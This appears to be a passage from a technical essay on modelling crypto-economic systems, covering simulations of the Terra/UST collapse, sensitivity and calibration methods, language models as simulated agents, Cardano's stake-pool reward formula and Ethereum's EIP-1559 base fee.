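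Assuming that companies leave independently makes a system look safer as it grows. Under that assumption, the share of companies leaving has a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. If any two departures have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation is 7.1 points, and it never drops below 6.9 no matter how many companies join. In a run, holders leave because others are leaving, so the correlation is far higher than 0.1.

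Terra's April 2019 white paper, by Evan Kereiakes, Do Kwon, Di Maggio and Platias, includes a separate ten-year simulation. Transaction volume falls by 93% over three years and takes six years to recover. The protocol adjusts its fees and the rate at which it destroys LUNA every week, and validator rewards still grow steadily by about 15% a year. The white paper calls this scenario a "stern test" because it matches Bitcoin's worst fall.

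A 93% fall over three years averages 1.7% a week, which gives a weekly adjustment rule plenty of time to react. The simulation also measured validators' rewards rather than the stablecoin's price. The published graphs show volume, fees, the destruction rate and rewards, so they could not have shown the stablecoin losing its one-dollar price.

### Exits that move the price

Liu, Makarov and Schoar, in *Anatomy of a Run*, used Terra's public ledger and exchange data to reconstruct the collapse. Many holders kept their UST in Anchor, a savings service that paid 19.5% a year. By April 2022, Terra's developers were subsidising Anchor by about $6 million a day. On 7 May two large addresses withdrew 375 million UST, the price slipped, and other holders withdrew too. Withdrawals sped up late on 9 May, when the total value of LUNA had fallen to that of the UST it was supposed to back. UST dropped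 to 75 cents, and by the end of 13 May it was below 20 cents.

During that week, users swapped $4.65 billion of UST for LUNA. The new LUNA diluted the old and its price fell, so each further dollar of UST swapped created more LUNA. This feedback can't happen in a simulation that draws LUNA's price from a random process and shows it to the agents, because the agents' exits don't affect the price.

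A small model shows how much depends on that effect. Let $M_0$ be the total value of LUNA before the run, and let each dollar of UST swapped reduce this value by $k$ dollars, because recipients sell their LUNA and other holders lose confidence. After $n$ dollars of swaps, the LUNA price is

$$\frac{P}{P_0} = \left(1-\frac{kn}{M_0}\right)^{1+1/k}$$

The fall in LUNA's total value contributes the 1 in the exponent, and dilution by new tokens contributes the $1/k$. Kurovskiy and Rostova put LUNA at $20 billion and UST at $18.7 billion before the collapse. With those figures:

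| Value lost per dollar swapped, $k$ | Fall in LUNA's price after $4.65 billion of swaps | Swaps that bring LUNA to zero |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 21% | no amount |
| 1 | 41% | $20 billion |
| 2 | 61% | $10 billion |
| 4 | 96% | $5 billion |

The outcome changes at $k = 20/18.7$, or about 1.07. Below that value, LUNA can cover every UST in existence, though at the threshold almost nothing is left for LUNA holders. Above it, the last UST holders get nothing. Two modellers who assumed $k = 0.5$ and $k = 2$ would reach opposite conclusions about the same protocol, and neither could have measured $k$ in a calm market.

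If $k$ is 4, staying and running are both equilibria. While everybody else stays, a small holder who leaves gives up 19.5% interest and gains nothing. Once everybody else runs, $5 billion of swaps makes LUNA worthless, and a holder who stays is left with a coin that has no value. In April 2022, a proof that nobody gains by being the only one to leave would therefore have been correct, and the search for a single profitable deviation would have confirmed it.

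Some modellers had included the feedback before the collapse. In *While Stability Lasts*, Klages-Mundt and Minca (2020) studied stablecoins backed by loans against crypto-assets. Speculators in their model decide how many stablecoins to create, taking into account the cost of having their collateral sold, which depends on the stablecoin's own price. Klages-Mundt and Minca proved that the system has both stable and unstable regimes.

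cLabs also included feedback. Celo has a token much like LUNA, called CELO, but it holds a reserve of other crypto-assets too. If those other assets are worth less than half of the stablecoins in circulation, the simulation reduces both demand for the stablecoin and the value of CELO in proportion. Permanent losses of the one-dollar price occurred in well under 1% of the 100,000 simulated paths, and cLabs traced them to this feedback. The low figure therefore depends on the threshold of one half. If users start to worry when the reserve covers 80%, the spiral begins earlier.

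The simulation also keeps the total value of publicly held CELO at or above one and a half times that of the other reserve assets, on the argument that an attacker could otherwise buy control of the network and take those assets. The argument may be right, but this floor rules out CELO falling to zero on its own, as LUNA did.

### Tuning a simulation to a known collapse

After UST collapsed, researchers could choose parameters that reproduce the collapse. Calandra, Rossi and colleagues did this in their 2024 paper *Making Algorithmic Stablecoins More Stable* to compare possible repairs. In their simulation, the probability that a trade is a sale of UST starts at one half and then drifts at random. They call the size of these random steps volatility.

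The simulation includes a "panic zone", which was added to make a run possible. In one version, if the price moves more than five cents from a dollar, the probability of selling drifts upwards, and it drifts faster the lower the price falls. In another, the program switches to a steep panic curve once the probability of selling exceeds 70%.

The original Terra design collapsed in 28 of 30 runs in which volatility was raised step by step. A version that restored the swap's capacity faster collapsed in 24, and one with a reserve of another stablecoin worth 20% of the supply collapsed in seven.

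The count of 28 collapses is weak evidence of how fragile Terra was, because the runs continued until volatility was 21 times its starting value. On average, the original design collapsed after about 71,000 of the 100,000 steps. If the runs had stopped at 50,000, there would presumably have been far fewer collapses, and if they had gone on past 100,000, there might have been 30. The comparison between designs is more useful, since all three were tested under the same rise in volatility. The reserve clearly helped. The difference between 28 and 24 could easily be chance, because two equally fragile designs would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time.

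Even the success of the reserve depends on the panic rule. The simulated sellers react to the price or to recent selling pressure, not to how much of the reserve is left. Liu and colleagues suggest that real traders did consider this in May 2022. Traders knew that the funds available to defend UST were much smaller than the amount outstanding, so they may have doubted that the defence would succeed. A partial reserve could slow a run in the simulation but speed it up in reality, as holders hurry to sell before the reserve is empty.

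A model tuned to match one outcome needs testing against another. The small model above fits the fall in LUNA's price if $k$ is about 4.3, since $4.65 billion of swaps then wipes out $20 billion of value. It also predicts that the swaps create enough LUNA to make supply about nine times as large by the time the price has fallen to a hundred-thousandth of its starting value. According to Calandra and colleagues, supply actually rose from 340 million to 6.5 trillion, or 19,000-fold. The effect of each swap must therefore have changed during the collapse, so a constant $k$ can't be right even though it fits the price.

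To show that the programmed rules caused the real collapse, a modeller would also have to rule out other sets of rules that produce the same price curve. There are many, because a curve that falls from one dollar to zero isn't hard to match.

### Nine choices that can settle a result

Earlier cases in mining, proof-of-stake and audits had the same kinds of faults. The table lists the choices that matter most, how each can affect a result, and a test that would reveal the effect.

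| Choice | Possible fault | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Price process | Crashes are too rare, or agents' sales don't affect the price | Replay a real crash, then let sales move the price |
| Horizon | The run ends before a delayed gain or loss arrives | Double the length until the conclusion stops changing |
| Time step | Events happen and reverse between two steps | Halve the step and compare |
| Population mix | Nobody is large enough to start a run or control a vote | Give a few agents most of the tokens |
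| Share of strategic agents | The strategic few hardly affect the market they adapt to | Raise the share from one agent to all |
| Starting state | The system stays near the outcome where it began | Start from many states, including bad ones |
| Costs | Free trades or free electricity change which strategy pays | Raise each cost until the best strategy changes |
| Noise | Random behaviour hides a small gain, or shocks are too mild | Switch it off, then double it, with new seeds |
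| Stopping rule | The end point determines how many runs fail | Fix it beforehand and report several end points |

The selfish-mining runs of two simulated days were too short, the 100 strategic validators among 3,000 had too little influence on the price, and the voting committee's starting state decided its outcome. The choice of strategy menu and the value of γ in selfish mining can also decide the answer in advance.

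The population mix matters particularly for runs. Calandra and colleagues drew their traders' balances from an exponential distribution fitted to Bitcoin wallets. In that distribution, the richest 1% of holders own less than 6% of the tokens, and the largest of a million wallets holds only about 14 times the average. The two addresses that started the run on UST together withdrew about 2% of the supply. Liu and colleagues found that large, sophisticated investors left first and lost much less, while many small holders were still buying on 8 and 9 May. A simulation without very large holders can't reproduce that sequence.

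Assumptions about trading costs can be equally decisive. Calandra and colleagues set trading fees to zero because they considered them unimportant for their purpose, and cLabs assumed that a single representative trader makes every trade that is profitable after a 0.5% fee. In the actual run, most Anchor depositors didn't use the swap at all. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the swap's fees and to uncertainty about the price depositors would get for the LUNA. The largest swapper among the depositors was Alameda Research, a trading firm with privileged access to the exchange FTX. A simulation with free and instant swaps would overestimate how many people help to restore the price, and how quickly.

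The starting state should at least be consistent with the results. cLabs gives an initial demand of 20 million Celo Dollars and says that half of the paths end below it. But the range it reports for year 30 runs from 40,000 to 50 trillion, and the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale is about 1.4 billion. Either the range came from a different starting value or it contains a mistake. Readers need to know which, because demand relative to the reserve determines how safe the coin looks at the outset.

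### Calibration and its limits

Calibration means setting a simulation's parameters from observed data. It works best for quantities that appear often and don't depend on the event under study, such as the time between blocks, ordinary trading fees or the distribution of balances. Terra's ledger was public, so a modeller could have used UST holders' real balances instead of Bitcoin balances.

Calm periods contain almost no information about panic. The obvious exception for UST was May 2021, when the coin lost its fixed price and then recovered. A modeller who fitted the strength of the swap mechanism to that episode would have overestimated it, because the apparent strength came from two large buyers. Liu and colleagues show that Terra's own developers made nearly all of the swaps, and presumably kept the LUNA instead of selling it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that a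 trading firm, Jump Trading, also bought UST to support the price. Other traders didn't know about this help, and there was much less UST to support than there was later.

A modeller can check for this kind of mistake by fitting the parameters to one part of the data, freezing them, and testing the predictions on the rest. Splitting a single coin's history rarely helps, because a coin seldom has more than one collapse, so the test data may need to come from other coins. Yip compared 18 stablecoins in May 2022 and found that those with more reserve assets, adjusted for risk, lost less of their circulating value on average. A simulator fitted to UST alone could be run with each of the other coins' reserves to see whether it reproduces that pattern.

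The other coins aren't fully independent tests, since the same panic hit them all. A simulator that reproduces what happened to 17 coins in that fortnight has therefore passed closer to one test than 17. Liberty Street Economics' *Runs on Stablecoins* (2023), from the New York Fed, reports that the total market value of stablecoins fell by $25.63 billion between 1 and 16 May. UST accounted for at most about $18.7 billion of this, so other coins lost roughly $7 billion.

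### Changing one parameter, or all of them

A sensitivity analysis measures how much the conclusion changes as the parameters change. The simplest kind starts from a base case and varies one parameter at a time. A global analysis varies them all together, so it also finds effects that appear only when several parameters change at once.

Calandra and colleagues ran the original Terra design 270 times before they began raising the volatility within a run. They combined three levels of volatility, three sizes of the pool that limits how much UST the swap can handle, and three recovery periods for that pool, with ten runs for each combination. Adding up their results over the recovery periods gives the number of collapses in 30 runs:

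| Pool size | Volatility 0.0001 | Volatility 0.0005 | Volatility 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0 | 6 | 15 |
| 500,000 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The design fails half the time when the pool is small and the market is volatile. A modeller who takes the lowest volatility and the largest pool as the base case and changes one parameter at a time would miss this. Raising the volatility, shrinking the pool or changing the recovery period causes no collapses on its own, so the modeller would conclude that none of the three matters.

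A global analysis of all 27 combinations gives a different result. Pool size alone accounts for 38% of the variation in the number of collapses, volatility alone for 21%, and the interaction between them for another 28%. The recovery period by itself accounts for less than 2%, and other interactions and chance account for the remaining 12% or so. This breakdown is more useful to someone redesigning the protocol than the total of 23 collapses in 270 runs, because it shows which parameter is worth changing.

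But these percentages depend on the ranges. If volatility were held at its lowest value, there would be no variation to explain. A researcher could also report only the largest pool, with no collapses in 90 runs, or only the smallest pool at the highest volatility, with 15 in 30. Fixing the ranges before the first run and giving a reason for each removes that freedom. The reasons can come from data. For example, the upper limit for volatility could be the highest recorded for any comparable coin, plus a margin in case it goes higher.

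Ten runs per combination is also very few. If a combination collapses in none of ten runs, its true collapse rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. The table's zeros are strong evidence only when combined, as in the 90 runs with the largest pool. Calandra and colleagues study the explosion in LUNA's supply in a separate simulation, so those 90 runs probably omit much of the harm a larger pool could do by letting holders create LUNA faster.

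The most informative number to publish is often the value at which the conclusion reverses. "Stable in 99% of runs" is hard to judge without knowing how the modeller chose the inputs, whereas traders, critics and designers can use their own estimates to dispute "stable as long as each dollar redeemed takes less than $1.07 off the value of LUNA". The equivalent for the early Terra analysis would have been that a 2% fee covers the loss of half the users, which sounds much less safe than solvency in the most extreme conditions.

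cLabs' study of Celo has its faults, but it is a good example of disclosure. It publishes tables of its parameters, explains where most of them came from, calls many of the choices "necessarily subjective" and warns that other settings would give other results. It also lists what it left out, including large attacks. A sceptical reader can use all this to rebuild the model with a weaker floor under CELO or an earlier panic.

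### Language models as agents

A programmer can also let a language model make each agent's decisions, describing the agent's situation in a prompt and asking what it does next. This avoids writing a panic rule by hand, but it moves the assumption into the prompt. An agent told to protect its savings will probably leave earlier than one told to earn the highest return. The wording of the prompt, the choice of model and the temperature (how randomly the model picks its words) are therefore parameters that belong in the sensitivity analysis. Because they can interact, a global analysis suits them better than changing one at a time.

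If a thousand agents share a model and a prompt, see the same news and answer at a temperature of zero, they will nearly all leave at the same moment, so the simulated run is the result of copying one decision a thousand times. Raising the temperature spreads the exits out, but the programmer chooses the amount of spread, so it does not measure how real holders differ. It would be better to mix several models and prompts and check the spread of exit times against ledger data like that of Liu and colleagues.

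Holding out data is also harder with a language model. Any model trained after May 2022 almost certainly had accounts of Terra's collapse in its training data, so if it plays a UST holder who sells in time, it may be reproducing those accounts. Changing the names and numbers in the prompt partly helps. A stronger test is to describe a coin that resembles UST but holds a full reserve of dollars, so that running brings no benefit. If the simulated holders run anyway, the model is probably reproducing the Terra story rather than responding to the incentives.

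## Did deployed systems behave as the proofs and simulations said?

Cardano's rewards for stake pools and Ethereum's fee rule are among the few crypto-economic mechanisms with a published equilibrium proof, a published simulation and several years of public data. Cardano's rule kept individual pools small, as its designers had proved it would, but a few dozen organisations now control most of the stake by running many pools each. Ethereum's rule did most of what theorists expected, and it also oscillated as some of them had predicted.

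### Cardano's reward formula

Cardano is a proof-of-stake blockchain whose token is called ADA. Most holders delegate their ADA to a stake pool, whose operator runs the servers that produce blocks and shares the rewards with them. The system would be centralised if everybody picked the same pool.

Brünjes, Kiayias and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Sharing Schemes for Stake Pools*, proved that this happens if rewards are simply proportional to size. Let σ be a pool's share of all stake, $R$ the total reward and $c$ the fixed cost of running a pool. The pool receives $\sigma R$, so for each unit of stake its members earn

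$$\frac{\sigma R - c}{\sigma} = R - \frac{c}{\sigma}$$

A larger pool spreads the cost over more members and always pays better, so no equilibrium has more than one pool. Brünjes and colleagues then simulated 100 players who took turns at random to make their best available move. All the stake ended up in one pool after about 100 iterations. This happened whether the run began with no pools, with ten equal pools, or with a pool for every player who could afford one.

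Their remedy caps the rewards of a pool at a share β = 1/$k$ of the stake, where $k$ is the desired number of pools. It also pays a bonus for the operator's own stake in the pool, called the pledge. A pool with stake σ and pledge λ, both counted only up to the cap, receives

$$r(\sigma,\lambda) = \frac{R}{1+\alpha}\left[\sigma + \alpha\lambda\,\frac{\sigma-\lambda(1-\sigma/\beta)}{\beta}\right]$$

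For a pool at the cap, which Cardano users call saturated, the bracket reduces to $\beta + \alpha\lambda$. Cardano uses $\alpha$ = 0.3 and $k$ = 500, raised from an initial 150. A saturated pool with no pledge gets 77% of the maximum reward, and it gets the full amount only if its operator pledges all of the pool's stake. The operator deducts its costs from the reward, keeps a percentage of the rest as its margin, and shares what remains among all members in proportion to their stake.

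Brünjes and colleagues proved that this game has an equilibrium with exactly $k$ saturated pools, run by the $k$ players who would profit most from a saturated pool. Each operator takes the highest margin that still keeps its pool as attractive as the best one the next player in line could offer. In one simulated example with ten pools and α = 0.5, the richest operator, with 7.7% of all stake, could keep a margin of 23%, while the tenth could keep 0.3%.

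In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, every operator would raise its margin to 100%, so the proof assumes that players look ahead and expect the $k$ most attractive pools to fill up. That expectation makes sense only if members compare pools and move to better ones. The proof also assumes that each player runs at most one pool and owns no more than 1/$k$ of the stake, and that all stake takes part.

The simulations of the capped scheme, again with 100 players, settled on ten equal pools run by the operators the theorem predicted. Brünjes and colleagues varied the costs, the pledge bonus and the distribution of wealth, and let several players move at once. But each simulated player could still run only one pool, so the simulations could not show whether players would choose to run more if allowed.

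A trial network before the launch used $k$ = 100 and attracted more than 900 pools, with about 70% of the stake in the first 100. Brünjes and colleagues describe this as in line with their analysis, which is roughly fair, but the trial set α to zero and so did not test the pledge bonus.

### Simulating operators with several pools

Cardano switched to stake pools in July 2020. Nearly two years later, Christina Ovezik and Aggelos Kiayias simulated agents who could run as many pools as they liked, in the Blockchain Technology Lab's *Pool Splitting Behaviour and Equilibrium Properties in Cardano’s Rewards Scheme* (2022). With 1,000 agents, $k$ = 10 and Cardano's actual α of 0.3, the system settled on ten pools with ten different operators. With α = 0.003, it also settled on ten pools, but one operator ran half of them, a difference that the number of pools alone would not show.

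The Nakamoto coefficient, the smallest number of independent operators who together control more than half of the stake, was 6 in the first run and 2 in the second. In larger runs with unequal wealth, it was 47 for $k$ = 100 and 88 for $k$ = 200. These values were slightly below the ideals of 51 and 101 because agents rich enough to fill a pool alone opened several pools.

In these runs, an α of 0.1 was enough to prevent most pool splitting with 1,000 agents, but an α of 0.215 was only just enough with 10,000 agents and higher values of $k$. A typical operator's stake shrinks as the population grows, so the same bonus matters less relative to the cost of running a pool. This trend looks more worrying in hindsight, as it suggests that 0.3 might be too low for Cardano, which has more than a million delegators, although the runs at 0.3 looked reassuring.

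### The record

Henin (2026), in *Where stake concentrates across the pool population*, analysed the network for Input Output, the company that developed Cardano. The table compares his figures for spring 2026 with the predictions. A pool needs about 3 million ADA to have a 95% chance of producing a block in each five-day reward period.

| | Theorem and 2020 simulations | 2022 simulations | Cardano in 2026 |
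|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pools | 500 | 500 times the share of ADA that people stake, or about 290 | 731 with at least 3 million ADA, and 1,987 smaller |
| Saturated pools | All | Nearly all | 8 |
| Pools per operator | One, by assumption | One, except for very rich agents | Several for at least 71 organisations |
| Pledge | The operator's whole stake | The operator's whole stake | Under 1% of the pool, for 78% of staked ADA |

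The cap did prevent giant pools, since only seven exceed it. But the 83 organisations Henin could identify together hold 76.7% of the stake in the 731 larger pools. According to Input Output's overview of the same research, such organisations have increased from 23 to 85, while single-operator pools have fallen from 555 to 291. A community analysis, *The Rising Influence of Known Pool Groups in Cardano Block Production*, also found that groups of pools have more influence over block production than single pools.

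Measures of decentralisation depend heavily on which pools are counted as one operator. *Analysis of Cardano's incentive mechanism* (Lopez de Lara, 2025), also written for Input Output, reports a Nakamoto coefficient that rose from about 20 to nearly 80. But in Henin's data, the ten largest organisations hold 39.1% of the stake in the larger pools and the 48 largest hold 68.7%, so the top 25 must hold more than half. The two studies are only six months apart, so the difference probably comes from Henin attributing more pools to common owners rather than from a sudden change in the network.

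Low participation explains part of the shortfall in saturated pools. People stake only about 57% of the available ADA, and Lopez de Lara calculates that this could fill at most 289 pools. The 2022 simulations predicted a reduction of this kind, but not that the stake would be spread over hundreds of half-empty pools, with hardly any at the cap.

### Why the pledge bonus didn't stop pool splitting

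Lopez de Lara calls the pledge bonus a highly effective deterrent to splitting, while Henin concludes that it has never worked. Lopez de Lara's best evidence comes from two nearly saturated pools that each produced 87 blocks in the same period. The one with a pledge of 74 million ADA earned 8,850 ADA more than the one with a pledge of 203,000 ADA. This confirms that the software applies the formula correctly, but it doesn't show that the bonus changed anybody's behaviour.

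Henin's evidence about behaviour is stronger, though his argument that pledging is irrational is wrong. He compares the bonus, worth at most 0.68% a year on pledged ADA, with the 2.3% that anyone can earn by delegating, but pledged ADA earns the bonus on top of its ordinary share of the pool's rewards. By his own figures, a saturated pool whose stake belongs entirely to its operator earns 2.27 million ADA a year on 77 million, or 2.95% before costs, so pledging does pay for somebody who owns the coins.

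The weakness is that an operator can split its pledge between saturated pools without reducing its total bonus. The bonus for a saturated pool is proportional to its pledge, λ, so 10 million ADA earns the same total bonus in one full pool as it does divided between two. Splitting is a disadvantage only because each pool then looks less attractive to members, so the defence against it depends on members noticing the difference.

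Most delegators have little reason to move to a pool with a larger pledge. A pledge of 10 million ADA raises the return on a saturated pool from about 2.27% to 2.36% a year. The median delegator holds 32 ADA, according to Input Output, and would gain less than 0.03 ADA a year by moving to such a pool. At the average transaction fee of 0.32 ADA given by Lopez de Lara, the move would take more than eleven years to pay for itself. Input Output found that 42% of delegators had kept the same pool for at least 2.7 years. About half of all moves made no noticeable difference to the return, and moves to more expensive pools were as common as moves to cheaper ones. Holders of more than a million ADA, who own 65% of the staked total, move four or five times as often as the smallest holders. In the simulations, however, agents reconsidered their choices constantly and moved for free.

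Operators are also slow to react. In October 2023, Cardano halved the minimum fixed fee that pools must charge, from 340 ADA to 170. Two years later, 340 ADA was still the most common fee for pools of every size. At its *Apr 30, 2026* (2026) meeting, the Cardano Parameter Committee finalised another reduction in fixed costs, which gives researchers a second chance to measure how operators respond.

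Even with attentive members, the theoretical protection against splitting is weak at Cardano's actual settings. Brünjes and colleagues proved that a profit-seeking operator needs a stake of at least

$$t\left(s - \frac{c-\tilde c/t}{R}\left(1+\frac1\alpha\right)\right)$$

to control $t$ saturated pools at the equilibrium. Here $s$ is the stake of the rival it has to displace, $c$ is the highest cost among its rivals, and $\tilde c$ is its own cost for all its pools, which share the same servers. The required stake grows with $t$, but only if the amount in brackets is positive.

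Henin puts the cost of running a single pool at roughly 390 ADA per reward period. The maximum pledge bonus is 7,169 ADA for a pledge of 77 million ADA, so saving 390 ADA is worth as much as pledging 4.2 million. An operator who runs many pools on shared servers can therefore outbid a rival who pledges up to about 4.2 million ADA, without pledging anything. Most stake is in pools with a pledge below 1%, or 0.77 million ADA for a saturated pool, so the bound is usually negative and rules out nothing. The theorem is correct, and anyone with estimates of operators' costs and pledges could have done this calculation before the launch.

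Some of the largest operators also don't fit the model's description of a player. Exchanges and firms that stake on behalf of clients hold 34.9% of the stake in the larger pools. They control where the coins go but can't pledge them, because the coins belong to customers. Ovezik and Kiayias's simulations included exchanges only in a final experiment, which modelled them as agents with large stakes of their own. A further 32 large organisations could pledge but pledge almost nothing.

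The proposal CIP-0050 would pay a pool rewards on at most 100 times its operator's pledge. Henin (2026) points out that splitting a pool would then leave the total limit unchanged. Half of all staked ADA is in pools whose pledge is 0.07% of their stake or less, and these pools would collect rewards on at most 7% of their stake. In a simulation with attentive members, they would leave for pools with higher pledges. A more useful simulation would also include exchanges and give most members the inertia they have shown since 2020.

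### Would Cardano have centralised without the cap?

No giant pool has formed, as the theorem predicts, but this is weak evidence that the cap prevented one. The predicted collapse into a single pool depends on members chasing small differences in return. At Henin's cost estimate, running a saturated pool costs about 1.6% of its rewards. Under proportional rewards, running a pool five times as large would cost only 0.3%. Its members would earn about 0.03 percentage points more a year, which is less than the difference in return they already ignore when choosing between pools with different pledges.

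Cardano might therefore have kept many pools even under the proportional scheme, at least for a long time. The cap probably matters more to exchanges, which earn nothing on stake above it and so have a clear reason to open another pool. That would explain both the small pools and the large groups of pools with one owner. Testing this would require either a comparable network without a cap or data from before and after a change in $k$, with pools grouped by owner.

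### Ethereum's base fee

Until August 2021, Ethereum users bid for space in a block and paid whatever they had bid, so they had to guess what others would offer. EIP-1559, a change to the protocol that took effect on 5 August, introduced a base fee that everyone in a block pays per unit of computation, or gas. The protocol destroys the base fee, and users can add a tip for the block's producer. If $b_t$ is the base fee for block $t$, $g_t$ the gas it uses and $T$ the target, the next base fee is

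$$b_{t+1} = b_t\left(1+\frac18\cdot\frac{g_t-T}{T}\right)$$

At launch, $T$ was 15 million gas and a block could hold twice that. The base fee therefore changes by 12.5%, up after a full block and down after an empty one.

Tim Roughgarden analysed the incentives before the launch, in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain* (2020). He proved three main results:

- A user does best by stating the most it is willing to pay, with a tip just large enough to cover the producer's cost of including the transaction.
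- A producer can't gain by adding fake transactions or leaving out ones that pay.
- A producer and its users can't gain as a group by making a private deal, because the protocol destroys the base fee whatever they agree.

The result for users holds only if the base fee isn't "excessively low", that is, if everyone willing to pay it fits into the block. Otherwise users have to compete through tips, as in the old auction. If demand suddenly supports a base fee ten times as high, the fee takes 20 full blocks, or about four minutes, to reach that level.

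The result for block producers assumes they care only about the current block. Azouvi, Goren and colleagues later showed in *Base Fee Manipulation in Ethereum's EIP-1559 Transaction Fee Mechanism* (2023) that producers who plan ahead can sometimes profit by leaving blocks empty to push the base fee down, even with less than half of the mining power.

Barnabé Monnot of the Ethereum Foundation built agent-based simulations of the rule before it launched, beginning with *Stationary behaviour of EIP 1559 agent-based model* (2020). His users arrived at random, differed in how much they valued a transaction and how much they disliked waiting, and sent one if it seemed worth the price. With steady demand, the base fee settled and blocks used about the target amount of gas. He also simulated users who raised their tips to overtake others. This strategy matters mostly while the base fee lags behind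 demand, which is the exception in Roughgarden's theorem.

### Chaotic fees and average blocks

*Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market* (2021), by Leonardos, Monnot and colleagues, showed that the base fee can move chaotically even when average demand is steady and the same kind of users arrive for every block. *Optimality Despite Chaos in Fee Markets* (2022), by some of the same researchers, showed that average block sizes nevertheless stay close to the target.

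The cause is that users react too strongly to small price changes. Suppose that near the equilibrium a 1% rise in the base fee reduces the gas users want by η% of the target. If the base fee is 1% too high, the update leaves it about $(1-\eta/8)$% too high, so the error shrinks only if η is below 16.

For example, suppose users who want $2T$ of gas arrive for each block, and the prices they will pay are spread evenly between 0 and 200. The base fee should be 100, η is 1, and the fee settles smoothly. If the prices are instead spread between 95 and 105, the right base fee is still 100, but η is 20. Starting from 101, the base fee goes to 98.5, 102.2, 96.5, 104.9 and 92.0. It then keeps jumping between about 92–95 and about 103–107 without settling into a repeating cycle. Blocks are full when the fee is in the low range, and at most a third of the target, sometimes empty, when it is in the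 high range. Even so, the average block is only about 5.6% above the target.

This average follows almost entirely from the update rule. After $n$ blocks, the base fee is its starting value multiplied by every factor $(1+x_t/8)$, where $x_t = (g_t - T)/T$. If the base fee neither grows without bound nor falls toward zero, the average of $\ln(1+x_t/8)$ must be close to zero. Since $x_t$ always lies between −1 and 1, the average block size must then be between the target and 6.3% above it, however users behave.

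### What the Ethereum data can distinguish

Reijsbergen, Sridhar and colleagues examined the first weeks of data under EIP-1559 in *Transaction Fees on a Honeymoon* (2021). They found that the fee rule met its goals on average, but block sizes swung sharply from one block to the next, and the base fee responded slowly to bursts of demand such as sales of digital collectibles. Yulin Liu, Yuxuan Lu and colleagues found in *Empirical Analysis of EIP-1559* (2022) that users in the same block paid more similar prices after the change and waited less time, while the general level of fees hardly changed.

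Most of the predictions held. Roughgarden had warned that no fee mechanism was likely to make fees much lower, because the underlying problem was a shortage of block space. Bidding became easier, and the difficulties during bursts of demand were those that his theorem had excluded and that Monnot had illustrated with strategic users. However, the theory left out producers' other income. Traders pay for a particular position within a block, so a tip can be a bid to be first, not just to be included. Bahrani, Garimidi and Roughgarden proved in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design in a Post-MEV World* (2024) that once producers profit from the contents of a block, no useful fee mechanism can by itself give both users and producers the right incentives.

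Some of the successful predictions are more informative than others. Average block sizes near the target are very weak evidence of how users behave, because the update rule produces that result for any demand that keeps the base fee within bounds. Even a tenfold rise in the base fee over a month would hardly affect the average, because a month contains about 200,000 blocks. Almost any theory would also predict stable fee levels if the amount of block space barely changes.

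Random gaps between blocks could also have caused the swings in block size, which look like better evidence for the chaotic model. Ethereum still used proof-of-work in 2021, so the time between blocks was random. A block found forty seconds after the last one had many more new transactions to include than one found after two seconds. Suppose users ignored the base fee and sent transactions at a constant rate that matched the target on average. If each block took only what had arrived since the last one, about 14% of blocks would be full and 10% would use less than a tenth of the target.

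If random timing causes the swings in block size, the size of each block should depend mainly on the length of the gap before it. If users overreacting to prices cause them, a full block should tend to precede a nearly empty one even when the gaps are equal. Ethereum's switch to proof-of-stake in September 2022 provides a natural test, because blocks have since come at fixed intervals of 12 seconds. Swings caused by random timing should have largely disappeared then, while those caused by overreaction should have continued.
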